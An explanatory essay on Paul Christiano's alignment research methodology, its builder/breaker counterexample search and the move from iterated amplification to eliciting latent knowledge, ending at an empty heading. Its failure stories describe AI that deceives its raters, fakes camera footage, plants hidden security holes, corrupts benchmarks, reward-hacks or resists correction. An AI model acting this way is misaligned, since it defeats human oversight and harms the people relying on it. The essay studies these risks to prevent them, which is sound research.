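# Paul Christiano's "My research methodology" and the move from iterated amplification to eliciting latent knowledge

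## Why Christiano aimed for a worst-case solution

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them want. Paul Christiano is one of the field's best-known theorists. In 2017 he finished a PhD in learning theory, the mathematical study of what machines can learn from data. He then went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models. In March 2021, just after leaving OpenAI to return to theory, he published "My research methodology" on his Medium blog, AI Alignment, and on forums for alignment researchers. The essay explains how he looks for safe ways to train AI and why he sets himself a target that many of his colleagues consider too high. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, later adopted the method.

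The essay starts from a common way of training AI, learning from human feedback. A model produces answers, people rate them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. But people can only rate what they can see and understand, so a model can earn a high score either by doing the job or by producing something that looks well done to the raters, and developers can't tell which from the score alone.

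### The failure he wanted to rule out

In a December 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano called an AI "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do. "My research methodology" deals with a narrower and more serious failure, which Christiano calls egregious misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. A model that hides a bug in its code to avoid being retrained is egregiously misaligned, but one that merely misreads a request or writes buggy code is not.

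Christiano thinks the stakes are large. He told Filan that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure includes the chance that things go fine. If people failed at alignment as badly as possible, he would put the loss close to 100%.

One reader of the essay asked whether bad news about some kind of AI should lead people not to build it. Christiano's remarks to Filan explain why he does not rely on that. If handing work to AI is far more efficient than any alternative, people cannot comfortably opt out, and getting everyone to opt out together may be a very hard coordination problem. They also cannot count on changing course later. In a scenario he imagines, 10 billion humans live alongside 100 billion human-level AI systems, and by the time the humans notice that things are going badly, the systems can stop them from taking the work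 back.

So a safe method also has to be competitive, meaning that it costs little more and performs little worse than the unaligned benchmark, Christiano's term for the ordinary training method with no safety measures added. If the safe method were far more expensive, developers would still be tempted to use the ordinary one.

Most proposals for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on guesses about what neural networks learn, how they behave in new situations, and how this changes as they grow. Christiano wanted an algorithm that would work whatever the answers turned out to be. He therefore rejects a training algorithm if anyone can tell a plausible story, even an unlikely one, in which it leads to egregious misalignment or is uncompetitive. The term "worst-case" comes from theoretical computer science, where researchers judge an algorithm by the input it handles worst, such as a graph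 on which it runs slowly. Christiano uses a story about the world instead of a graph, and he concedes in the essay that this is a big departure that will make it harder to get traditional theorists on board.

A commenter tried to place Christiano's standard on a scale of strictness. Some labs will be satisfied once they can tell a story about how their scheme works. More careful ones will search hard for failures and go ahead if failure does not look like the most likely outcome. Christiano keeps going until he can think of no plausible failure. Even stricter people would worry about any failure that is logically and physically possible, or would demand a written argument, from concrete premises, that the scheme cannot fail. Christiano accepted the scale but saw no need for a firm line between the plausible and the merely possible. Over time, the best remaining failure story should become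 more far-fetched, until it is obviously not worth believing. He regarded the written argument as a more distant stopping point for the same kind of work, and expected experiments to gradually take over from theory on the way there.

### Why a harder target might be easier to work on

Christiano admits that a worst-case solution may be impossible, but he argues that, if one exists, aiming for it makes the research easier in some ways. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, so a researcher can assess many ideas without building any of them. An algorithm that has to work everywhere also has to work in simple or extreme situations, so the researcher can look for failures there, where reasoning is much easier than with a real neural network. Because the search covers such a wide range of possible failures, an algorithm that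 survives it has a good chance of working even if nobody knows what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive.

A commenter accepted only the last of these. The commenter pointed out that to approve an algorithm under the worst-case standard, you need a claim about every plausible story. It is hard to see how to get one without understanding the algorithm's behaviour, which is the work the quick method was meant to save. The usual worry about toy cases is the opposite, that solutions work on them and then fail on the real problem.

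Christiano replied that researchers can iterate quickly while failures are easy to find, until they reach an algorithm for which it is hard to think of a failure story. They can also work on toy cases until some algorithm handles all of them. He thought the field was a long way from either point. Once there, researchers would have to explain why no failure story exists, which might yield a strong argument for security. He suspected that they would by then have the right basic form of an algorithm, and said they should at that stage be putting more of their effort into applied work.

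I think the honest reading of this exchange is that both are right about different stages.

One counterexample is enough to reject an algorithm, so rejecting ideas on paper takes little work. Accepting one takes more, and Christiano's reply mostly postpones that work. Testing ideas on paper can also rule out good ones. ARC grants in its short account of the method that the method "may completely miss strategies" that exploit important structure in realistic models. An approach that works only because real networks are well behaved would fail the test on paper, even if it would have been perfectly safe in use.

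### The odds he gave himself

Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks like it works, meaning that nobody can come up with a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. This is a forecast about a research project, not his probability that AI will turn out well, which depends on many other things.

One of Christiano's reasons is that problems in theoretical research usually end up either solved or shown to be hard. If alignment is similar, sustained work should produce an algorithm or a good reason why there isn't one. But this comparison is too favorable to alignment because, as the essay itself mentions, academics tend to pick problems that are tractable. Christiano made the point more sharply a year later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), where he wrote that people chose to work on alignment because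 it is important, and that nobody is making sure the problem is soluble. The success rate on problems that experts picked because they looked solvable should therefore count for less here.

Christiano expected that even an unsuccessful search for a worst-case solution would probably turn up "hard cases", simple situations in which egregious misalignment feels inevitable. A clear hard case would give other researchers a specific problem to work on or to look for in real systems.

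His other reason is an intuition about what kind of failure egregious misalignment is, and people began arguing about it as soon as the essay appeared.

### Default outcome or strange failure?

In the first version of the essay, Christiano called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that we should be able to avoid however the empirical facts turn out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, replied that it seemed entirely natural to him, perhaps because of convergent instrumental goals. The idea, also known as instrumental convergence, is that an agent with almost any final goal does better if it gains resources and keeps others from switching it off or changing its goal, so very different agents end up pursuing the same dangerous things.

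Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic people in the field, objected more strongly. He said he and Christiano agreed that this is the default result of optimizing for almost anything. A newcomer who read the word "strange", he argued, would conclude that a giant model trained to please human raters is fine unless someone adds unusual code to make it turn on people. In his view, however, nobody could yet write even a sketch of code that would avoid the failure.

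Two people had found the wording misleading, so Christiano changed it, but he stood by what he had meant. He compared the case to unzipping a malicious file and finding that the computer now logs every keystroke and sends the log to a stranger. That is a strange and extreme thing for an unzipping program to do, and careful programmers should be able to rule it out whatever turns out to be true about compression. It is also, in a sense, what happens by default if nobody takes extensive countermeasures. This kind of failure interested him because it is so far from what anyone wanted that one can hope to rule it out even in the worst case. Few failures are like that; he thought, for example, that it would be hard to prevent AI from breaking the law in general, but that some grossly negligent kinds of law-breaking might be avoidable for much the same reasons as deception.

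A reader in the thread objected that "preventable" is too weak a word to support this argument, since sitting on a live grenade is preventable, and so is strapping rockets to an armchair and dying in the fireball. Christiano replied that the claim is trivial only if prevention means not running the AI at all. He meant that the failure seems avoidable by design, and that this impression does not depend on any particular fact about neural networks, so whether alignment is solvable may not depend on such facts either. He did not extend this intuition to everything people build. He said that if someone asked him for a bridge that stands even in the worst case, his gut response would be to wonder why that should be possible.

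Bridges had come up elsewhere in the thread, in defence of his original wording. One commenter wrote that most possible bridge designs would fall over, yet you could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. We learn little about the designs engineers will actually choose by counting the possible ones. The commenter thought instrumental convergence helped show that catastrophe is possible, but was too weak on its own to show that catastrophe is the expected result. Someone replied that the bet is safe only because somebody knows how to sketch a bridge that stays up, and nobody could do the equivalent for AI. Another reader added that bridges probably fell down quite often in the thousands of years before engineers had exact models.

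Much of the disagreement is over the word "default". Yudkowsky meant what happens when someone optimizes hard for nearly any goal with the methods now available. Even if people had no exotic technology and made no impressive safety efforts, Christiano did not think it followed that trying to build useful AI would lead to the same result. He said that he was far more hopeful than Yudkowsky about alignment research, and that this might account for a 25–50% reduction in the total risk (a separate estimate from his odds of finding an algorithm, though the figures match). More of their disagreement came from his belief that "winging it" could work for long enough that early AI systems would change the situation. He also did not accept that he was lulling people. He spent much of his time telling machine learning researchers to be more scared, and they mostly did not believe him.

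Philosophers still dispute the premise. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion that AI agents will seek power and disempower humanity. This supports the commenter who wrote about bridges. Evidence from training supports Yudkowsky, at least on the narrow point about newcomers. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a later post on LessWrong, training environments used for production models have led to egregious misalignment where the models engaged in reward hacking (collecting the training reward through loopholes instead of doing the task). The post describes what researchers have met so far as the easy version of the problem. If ordinary training can produce the failure, "strange" was a poor word for it. Christiano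 cared about a separate question, whether a better algorithm could reliably prevent it.

### The lesson of cryptography

Christiano defended his informal stories by pointing to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers started with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. The analogy had made Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography, much more pessimistic, and he asked why it had not done the same for Christiano. A security proof shows that a system withstands a certain class of attacks, under certain assumptions about what the attacker can do. Real attackers have repeatedly found ways in that the proofs did not cover.

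This is central to the method because the worst-case standard relies on people's ability to imagine failures. If experts with a mature mathematical theory kept overlooking attacks, being unable to think of a failure story is weak evidence that an algorithm is safe.

Christiano replied that he was not sure, and that he might become more pessimistic if he worked through concrete cases in which analyses had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways. But he doubted that a lack of imagination was the problem. In his experience, theorists can easily describe hypothetical ways to break a practical system, and the breaks remain because people do not care enough about security to fix them. He expected that even a layperson with a theoretical background, like himself, could take almost any system with a claimed security proof and soon find possible attacks that the proof does not rule out. He also questioned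 the comparison with cryptography, because a cryptographer has to hold off an adversary who already exists, while alignment is more about not creating one, and he did not know whether the two problems behave alike.

He suggested a test on SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote computers securely. The test would compare a published security proof with a modern implementation to see whether the proof had a material weakness and, if so, who could find it. He guessed that experts already knew of one, and that if they didn't, an interested layperson could probably find one with moderate effort. This was a prediction based on a quick skim of the proof. It would count against him if most of the attacks that defeated proven systems had surprised the specialists, and Dai's pessimism would then be the better lesson to draw.

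### What he left to experiment

Dai also asked whether Christiano would want more than the absence of a failure story before letting such an algorithm become very powerful. Christiano said he would want much more. He would like proofs of key properties where possible, and demonstrations of how the system could fail if important assumptions were wrong. He also wanted researchers to attack the system with hostile inputs, and to make the training procedure as bad as they could without invalidating the argument for its safety, then test the result extensively. Finally, he wanted them to check the main claims one by one and study how behaviour changes with scale.

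Experiments are useful well before that stage. They can measure a safe method's overhead, which theory can only estimate roughly and which people need to know to tell whether the method is competitive. They can also reveal unforeseen failures, or facts about real models that make alignment easier, and Christiano wanted to find these early. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the idea that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. He expected to learn a lot from trial and error.

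Christiano thought that even if theorists found a really good algorithm on paper, investment in applied work would probably exceed investment in theory by orders of magnitude. He also thought there was a roughly 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, in which case applied researchers would have to manage without one.

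## How the search for algorithms and counterexamples works

In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes his work as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He keeps several algorithms and several stories in mind at once, and what he does next depends on where he is stuck.

### The moves

Christiano likes to look for problems with a whole class of algorithms at once, meaning an idea that people could carry out in many ways. A commenter named Ofer tried this on every competitive scheme that uses helper models to make other models safe. In Ofer's failure story, no model is both capable enough to be a useful helper and weak enough that people can tell, without other helpers, whether it is egregiously misaligned. People following the scheme will then at some point train a misaligned helper and have no way to check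 it. Ofer pointed to evolution, which seems to have produced no animal between the first mammal and humans that met both conditions. If the story is right, it also rules out schemes that nobody has written down yet.

When Christiano can't find a failure story for a class of algorithms, he fills in more details. A vague proposal is hard to attack because some version of it might avoid any given failure, so making it more concrete makes failure stories easier to tell. The best result is a precise algorithm for which he still can't find a failure story. This is one way the search can succeed, and the next step is to implement the algorithm and see how it works in practice.

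When Christiano finds a story, he makes it more concrete to see whether it still makes sense. One of his examples is an AI that predicts what its cameras will show and picks the plans whose footage people rate highest. Its model of the world is better than the raters', so it may find a plan to quietly gain influence and use it to fake the footage. Christiano then works out how this could happen. Perhaps the AI edits some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody can understand, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Perhaps its job was to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

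Details like these can show that a story contradicts itself. Christiano found a contradiction in a story about an AI that simulates the world's physics in fine detail, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He fixed the story by giving the AI a less detailed model, and the algorithm failed again.

When Christiano finds a story in which an algorithm fails, he tries to design a new algorithm that handles the difficulty. If he can't think of one, he rechecks the stories for anything that conflicts with what he knows about the world. He may then add an explicit assumption and rule out every story that violates it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, people with aligned AI could do about as well.

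One commenter thought that alignment researchers were far too reluctant to add assumptions, and blamed a habit in machine learning of assuming nothing about the function a model has to learn. The commenter gave the example of an AI with built-in safety features that make it easier to oversee. The AI's predictive model might wrongly forecast that these features would survive actions that in fact destroy them. The commenter proposed assuming that this error is very unlikely, then testing the assumption in simulations. Assumptions like this make it easy to save an algorithm from a counterexample, but the argument for the algorithm's safety is then only as strong as the evidence for the assumption.

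If every algorithm looks doomed and he can't think of a new one, Christiano tries to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment could be impossible. He would also count such an account as a success, because it would show what makes the problem hard and perhaps which facts about the world any working approach must rely on.

A commenter compared this back-and-forth to advice from Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist who wrote a well-known paper on impossibility proofs in distributed computing. She and her colleagues often tried to prove a task impossible until they got stuck, then tried to find a way to do it. She warned against working only on the impossibility proof, because the task may turn out to be possible. The warning applies more strongly to Christiano because he would end up with an argument built from stories rather than a theorem, and a single new algorithm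 might overturn that argument.

### A round between builder and breaker

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned the two tasks into a game. A builder proposes training strategies and a breaker describes how they might fail. A footnote calls the method essentially the same as the one in the essay, although the description is slightly specialized to one problem: training a model to report what it knows, for example that someone has tampered with a camera. The part of the model that answers questions is the reporter. A round goes like this:

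1. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, an imagined situation in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. This may mean asking for more details and finding inconsistencies in them, or arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

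If the builder wins, the breaker looks for another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy. Before looking for one, though, the team often returned to step 3 so the builder could improve the description of the good reporter, sometimes with ideas borrowed from the bad one.

The game requires more of the builder than the essay does, because the builder has to describe what a successful model would be like inside. The breaker also has a clearer job, which is to describe a bad reporter that gives the same answers as the good one throughout training. The training score then does not favor the good reporter, and the breaker does not have to show that training would actually pick the bad one.

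The breaker can call something a failure only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. If a thief swaps a diamond for a fake and the model reports that the diamond is still there, that counts. If someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years, the right answer is much less clear, so Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside.

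They rarely worked out a strategy or a counterexample in full. They compared this to the way a mathematician leaves a proof informal because it could be formalized if necessary. If a vague counterexample could not be made precise, they would take that as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too much.

Another footnote compares the method with Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2015. Yudkowsky worried about AI systems that behave well until they reach some level of ability and then behave worse. In some of these cases the AI has no bad intention beforehand, so even reading its thoughts would give no warning, and people have to foresee the problem. Christiano and colleagues were more interested in how to produce research from day to day than in the philosophy behind it. They were also more open to weird counterexamples that seem plausible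 but unlikely, and they did not claim that their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI.

The game helps with a complaint made in a response below Yudkowsky's article, that people often have not explicitly modeled the problems they foresee, or cannot. The example given was AI systems that reason about themselves, where nobody had clearly described which abilities an AI would need for people's poor understanding of such reasoning to lead to catastrophe. A breaker who raised this worry would have to describe those abilities.

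### The logic of the search

A commenter on *My research methodology* put the goal into logical notation:

∃x ∀y P(x, y)

Here x is an alignment algorithm, y is a plausible world, and P(x, y) means that x is safe in y. The formula says that some algorithm is safe in every plausible world. Christiano also wants the algorithm to be competitive, which one can build into P. Tackling the formula directly is hard because every candidate algorithm raises a question about every world. The commenter's procedure splits the work:

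1. Choose any algorithm x and start an empty list of worlds, Y.
2. Look for a world in which x fails. If there is none, stop, because x is a solution. Otherwise add that world to Y.
3. Look for an algorithm that is safe in every world on the list. Make it the new x and go back to step 2.

In step 2, researchers only check whether a bad world exists, and in step 3 they only check whether a good algorithm exists, because the list is finite and they can go through it item by item. Computer scientists use the same loop to write programs automatically. Course notes from the University of Washington describe one call that finds a program that works on the inputs collected so far, and another that looks for an input on which that program fails.

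An invented example with three algorithms and four possible worlds shows how the loop runs:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | safe | fails | safe | fails |
| Algorithm B | safe | safe | fails | safe |
| Algorithm C | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The builder starts with A. The breaker finds that A fails in World 2, which goes on the list. The builder switches to B, which is safe in World 2, but the breaker finds that B fails in World 3. Only C is safe in both Worlds 2 and 3, so the builder switches to C. The breaker checks C against all four worlds and finds no failure, so the search ends.

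Considering two worlds was enough to arrive at C, but accepting it required checking all four. With real AI, nobody can list every plausible world, so the breaker can only report that they searched hard and found no counterexample.

If C fails in World 4, every algorithm fails somewhere, and the builder has to invent a fourth or assume something about the world. Ruling out World 4 would let C work, and ruling out World 3 would let B work. Ruling out only World 2 wouldn't help, since A also fails in World 4. The choice between B and C depends entirely on which assumption is easier to defend. If new algorithms keep failing too, the players can begin an argument for impossibility by asking what Worlds 2, 3 and 4 have in common.

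### What counts as plausible

The method depends on which worlds count as plausible. Kokotajlo, the commenter who placed Christiano's standard at level three on a five-level scale of strictness, pointed out that a loose standard of plausibility pushes the method towards level four, where any possible failure counts, and a strict one pushes it towards level two, where only likely failures count.

Christiano told Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, that he treats a story as basically plausible until someone shows otherwise. Christiano and colleagues similarly defended a very simplified test case. They said that a training strategy had to work in it, however unlikely the case was, because it was neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible.

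But the researchers did not use every possible counterexample. They ignored a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expected realistic training methods to prevent it. So in practice the standard was somewhere between levels three and four, and it depended partly on their judgement about what training can produce.

Shah thought this judgement was hard to copy. In his newsletter summary of the essay, he wrote that the underlying worry is always that people can't fully control which patterns of thought an algorithm learns or how those patterns behave in new circumstances. He thought a critic could raise this worry against any proposal.

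Christiano replied that this isn't yet a story, because a story has to end with something bad happening. He would start from "your algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened" and fill in the details to see whether it is plausible, including what kind of model training produced. That model has to do well in training and still be dangerous elsewhere. He would then try to refute his own story by finding a different model that does even better in training or is easier to learn. If he found one, training would probably not have produced the dangerous model.

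Shah responded with a template in which someone trains a model to do a task but overlooks a possible circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they missed, which then comes up in the real world. Shah could not usually fill in the details, because the people designing the training could presumably think of anything he could. Still, he argued that the story met Christiano's test, since there is surely some way to complete it that fits everything we know.

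Christiano said that he basically starts with this template, then asks what about the rule and the circumstance gets people killed. He admitted that deciding when to stop takes discretion. Every algorithm would fail if he accepted the template as it stands, but nobody could ever finish a story if he demanded a complete description of the model, with perhaps a billion parameters. So he lets himself ask for more detail on any part of a story a bounded number of times, then accepts the story as plausible enough.

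Shah said he and Christiano did not really disagree. He could not yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions, and he meant this as a comment on his own ability to use the method, not on its quality.

Christiano's rule is sensible, because if every algorithm fails a test, the test can't help researchers choose which one to work on. But the search also discards failures that nobody foresaw, like the kind in Shah's template, because nobody can describe them in advance, and being unable to describe a failure is not evidence that it is unlikely.

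A breaker can also prevent a story from being refuted by refusing to concede anything. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a breaker who claims that an AI has learned things people could not discover by ordinary science with reasonable resources. The builder suggests one method of discovery after another, and the breaker answers "no" each time. Christiano and colleagues did not see how the builder could catch such a breaker in a contradiction.

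### Does the game lead researchers away from ordinary methods?

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the game works best when it is cooperative. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, with the builder guarding against rejecting good plans and the breaker against accepting bad ones. A helpful breaker therefore looks for the objection that rules out as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can find only small technical faults, the plan is promising and the builder should work it out in more detail.

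Demski also warns against reading the breaker's objections as predictions. When the breaker objects that an AI trained by reward could wirehead, meaning that it would take control of the reward signal itself, the claim is only that the reward signal can't rule this out. Someone new to the field might wrongly conclude that researchers are confident it will happen. If someone proposed a plan that relied on the AI wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if it doesn't.

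Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disagreed with what he took the post to imply. He thought the game encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are considering only a tiny, contorted set of possible solutions and have lost touch with the real problem.

His example was an AI that has learned from a large body of data and from imitation. Developers then reward it for approaching a diamond but not for approaching other objects. He guessed that the AI would not begin with a detailed model of its own training. He argued that if the early rewards strengthen its concept of a diamond, it may never develop a desire to manipulate the training process.

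Turner accepted that this could be wrong. But he said a breaker's objection tends to lead people to conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, when they could ask which training conditions would make the objection true or false. He suggested an experiment in which researchers find the concepts that influence the AI's decisions before the reward training, then watch how that training connects those concepts to its behavior. Developers would have to accept their present uncertainty if they had to choose a plan tomorrow, but he saw no reason to abandon a promising method while they could still reduce that uncertainty.

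Demski replied that the builder can make this argument. He thinks of the game as a search in which people examine promising options more closely and return to neglected ones when they get stuck. They may well give counterexamples too much weight, but he would treat that as a fault in how they play. The builder can also argue from probabilities. Suppose a plan needs at least one coin to come up heads, and the breaker objects that all the coins could come up tails. With ten coins the chance is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high when the result is a catastrophe. With billions of coins the builder can ignore the objection. If an objection depends on something researchers can test, the builder can test it next.

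This partly persuaded Turner. He said he had not separated the ideal game from the game as he believed people usually play it, and that he should have aimed his criticism at the latter. He was relying on his own experience, which he said he recalled imperfectly. Neither of them gave a count of how often researchers had dropped a good method because of a far-fetched counterexample, so his criticism of the game in practice remains plausible but unproven.

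They still disagreed about how much experiments can show. Demski admitted he was biased against them because he did not see how to generalize with confidence from today's systems to much more capable ones. He compared it to guessing what lies over the next hill by looking only at this side. If he is right, the rule that lets the builder run a test is much less useful than it seems, since a breaker can always object that the result won't hold for a more capable system.

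Demski and Turner disagreed about the diamond example for a related reason. Demski expected a large enough network to contain, even before training, some part that already models the training process, so training would have to favor the intended part over the dangerous one. Turner expected early training to build simple features first, which would shape what the network learned later. He added that Demski's argument would be an objection to any loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), even a perfect one. Demski had already said that he expected safe training to need loss functions that examine the inside of the network as well as its outputs.

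## Why the work moved beyond iterated amplification

In *My research methodology*, Christiano discusses human feedback, then iterated amplification, then imitative generalization. He turns to each new method because he found a story in which the previous one fails. This sequence explains why he stopped expecting iterated amplification, which he had spent years developing, to be enough by itself.

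### Why the raters need help

Human feedback fails in the camera example from the previous section. The AI picks the plan whose predicted footage people would rate highest, which may be a plan to fake the footage. Faked footage can get a higher rating than footage from any honest plan because it can show results that no honest plan could achieve.

One reader of the essay illustrated this with goblins who build an AI about as clever as a human. They want it to assemble furniture, and they rate videos by how much furniture they see. But goblins lose track of anything out of sight. The AI turns off its cameras, drags in furniture from the office next door and turns the cameras back on. The goblins think it has made the furniture by magic and reward it. They also keep replacing the furniture that disappears from the office, so the AI can repeat the trick. A human would see through this immediately,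 but humans would be in the goblins' position with a much more capable AI.

Christiano thought this sort of failure was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and that it might take a long time to appear. That made it plausible enough to rule out human feedback under his worst-case standard.

Iterated amplification is meant to fix this by giving the raters AI assistants. An assistant might detect that a harmless-looking change to a configuration file opens a security hole. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to the assistants and combines their answers. Developers train a new AI on the results, and it becomes the assistant in the next round. Christiano puts debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, in the same family. The methods in this family depend on dividing a judgement into pieces small enough for someone to check.

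A later reviewer of the essay was unsure about this first step because using AI assistants might already assume that the problem of making AI trustworthy has been solved. The reviewer would not have counted on later rounds to fix that. Christiano's own objection applies even if the assistants are trustworthy.

### Why assistants can't check a learned model of the world

The objection is about inaccessible information, Christiano's term for facts that a model uses but that people can neither check nor readily get it to report. He had published an essay on the subject in 2020, and a critique, *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020), repeats some of his examples. In one, people can check a prediction of what Alice will say, but not a claim about what she is thinking. In another, they can check what appears on a computer screen more easily than whether someone has broken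 into the computer.

The critic also imagined a world that has machine learning but hasn't discovered Newton's laws. People there train a model that predicts the planets' positions in the sky very accurately. They want it to explain why the planets move as they do, but they don't know the right explanation, so they can only reward explanations that are short and sound plausible. Training then favors such explanations, even though they may be far from the truth. A commenter doubted that such a model would contain Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers predicted the movements of the stars without them. That is a fair point about planets, but the problem remains wherever a model relies on facts that people can't check.

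With enough assistants, people might work out the laws of gravity for themselves. The evidence is compact, and scientists have done it before. Christiano's failure story is about a model whose evidence is far too large for that:

1. Developers train an AI on a huge number of videos. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its errors, finds a model of the world that predicts them well.
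2. The model also predicts things that happen off screen, such as which code is running on a computer. These predictions are valuable and have no close substitute.
3. To check the model, the assistants would have to repeat the search for it in pieces. One could study half of the videos, another could study the rest, and each could report what its half implies about the world.
4. The reports would have to cover so many details that a trained assistant could not store them in its parameters.
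5. An assistant could not work out a report when asked for one either, because finding the model took far more computation than an assistant can use to answer a question.

This leaves no way to divide the work so that the assistants can check it. Christiano's story doesn't require the model to work out physics again each time it runs, though one reader wondered whether he meant that. The trained model can store its physics in its parameters, but the parameters don't include all the evidence that led training to choose this model over the others. The assistants need that evidence to judge whether the model is right.

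Translation is a more familiar case. A model can learn a language from a lot of text, but people who don't speak the language can't easily check what it has learned. The evidence for a word's meaning is spread over many sentences, so an assistant who looks at only a few may not be able to work it out. Shah pointed out in his newsletter that an AI might seek power only when working in that language, and its overseers might not notice.

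Developers who distrust such a model can refuse to use it, but then they can't compete with people who do. If they use it, they face the same problem as with human feedback. The AI may find a plan in which computers outside the cameras' view eventually fake the footage, and the assistants can't access the off-screen facts that would reveal this.

Christiano was not certain of this argument. He told Shah that it wasn't "super obvious" that amplification could not handle such cases, and that nobody had written up very clean arguments against it. Christiano and colleagues later made a more modest claim: assistants might be able to teach people everything the AI knows, but training them could take much more computation than training the AI itself. For example, they argued that training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does could easily take much more computation than training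 a more powerful AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. This claim is easier to defend because it depends only on how much computation is needed, and a method that needs too much already fails the test of competitiveness.

### Could developers avoid the problem by designing AI?

The critic who used the planets example thought Christiano had made a strong case against searching for a model and judging it only by its outputs. Engineers design airplanes and toothbrushes from an understanding of how they work, and the critic thought AI developers should work this way more often.

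Christiano replied that search was badly outperforming design in AI, and that nobody yet had a history of competitive designs to learn from. He was hopeful that AI systems might one day do the designing, which would let design also benefit from large amounts of computing power. But he saw his own job as preparing for the worst with respect to search. If that came to look hopeless enough, he would turn to design, and he hoped to have harder evidence by then to persuade others to do the same.

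Another commenter, who studied AI systems with hand-written learning algorithms, had a better reason to doubt that design would get around the problem. Even if the designers understand every part of such a system when they switch it on, once it reads a book it has knowledge that nobody put there and that may be hard to inspect. The commenter said that inaccessible information was still a very hard problem for these systems. Design would therefore help only if it covered what the system learns as well as how it learns.

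### How imitative generalization loses the concepts people need

Imitative generalization still involves a search, but for a description of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help from assistants, and use to predict the data well. If this works, people get the knowledge that gradient descent would have found, in a form they can use to tell whether someone has tampered with a camera.

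One can write the score of a description z as:

score(z) = log P(z) + log P(D | z)

Here D is the data. P(z) is how likely people think the description z is before they see the data, and P(D | z) is how well they predict the data using the description. The search is for the description with the highest score.

In Christiano's failure story, the best description is a simulation of the world in terms of atoms. The simulation includes the computer that stores the videos, so someone can find out what the videos show by reading the bits off the simulated computer, without knowing which atoms make up a person or a camera.

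Now suppose someone adds a fact h to the description, for example that a certain cluster of atoms is a person. The simulation already predicts the videos as well as possible, so h can't improve the predictions. The score changes only by:

log P(h | z)

A probability is never greater than 1, so this number is never greater than 0. If people give h a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, including h lowers the score by about 10 bits (using base-2 logarithms). A description that leaves h out therefore scores higher, and the search will tend to leave out every fact of this kind, even though people need these facts to tell whether anyone is safe.

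Christiano found a contradiction in this story, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the story doesn't require a complete simulation. The AI has to take shortcuts when modeling some parts of the world, but those shortcuts don't have to use human concepts. Its model might be more fine-grained than people are used to, or simpler but alien to them. As long as the AI can predict the videos without human concepts, adding them still lowers the score. Christiano concluded that this failure could probably happen, and went back to trying to improve or replace imitative generalization.

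Christiano and colleagues kept the argument but did not think the version about physics was very likely. They were far more worried about messy differences between human and AI thinking. Large language models already do some things internally that people can recognize and many that they can't. Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that these models mostly use human concepts that researchers haven't found yet, but they didn't want to rely on that. They also noted that a search might keep a familiar label such as "diamond" but change its meaning, which could be worse than dropping the label if nobody noticed the change.

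### Why not send the model back?

A reader of the essay asked why any of this would lead to egregious misalignment. The reader argued that people would surely notice that they could learn nothing from the model about the things they cared about, and could have the AI look for a different model before they used this one to choose a plan.

The reader is right that the story, as Christiano told it, contains no deception unless people go on to use the model. But rejecting the model can make the safe method uncompetitive. The search selected this model because it had the highest score. A model that people can use may predict less well or take much more computation to find, and a competitor who doesn't care about understanding the model can keep the original. The reader's answer could still work if the next-best model were nearly as good, but the method has to work even if it isn't. People might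 also fail to notice the problem if familiar words had changed their meaning.

Another option is to keep the model and learn to read it. Christiano and colleagues imagined that aliens simulating our universe give us their code and enough computing power to run it. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules on its own. With the code, people could watch the simulation run and might connect its parts to everyday objects within a few years. Once they found the right connection, it might be obviously right.

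Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on that possibility. They wanted a procedure for recognizing the right connection in any model, even if it was too slow to use in practice, and the problem of finding one led to ELK.

### When Christiano changed his mind

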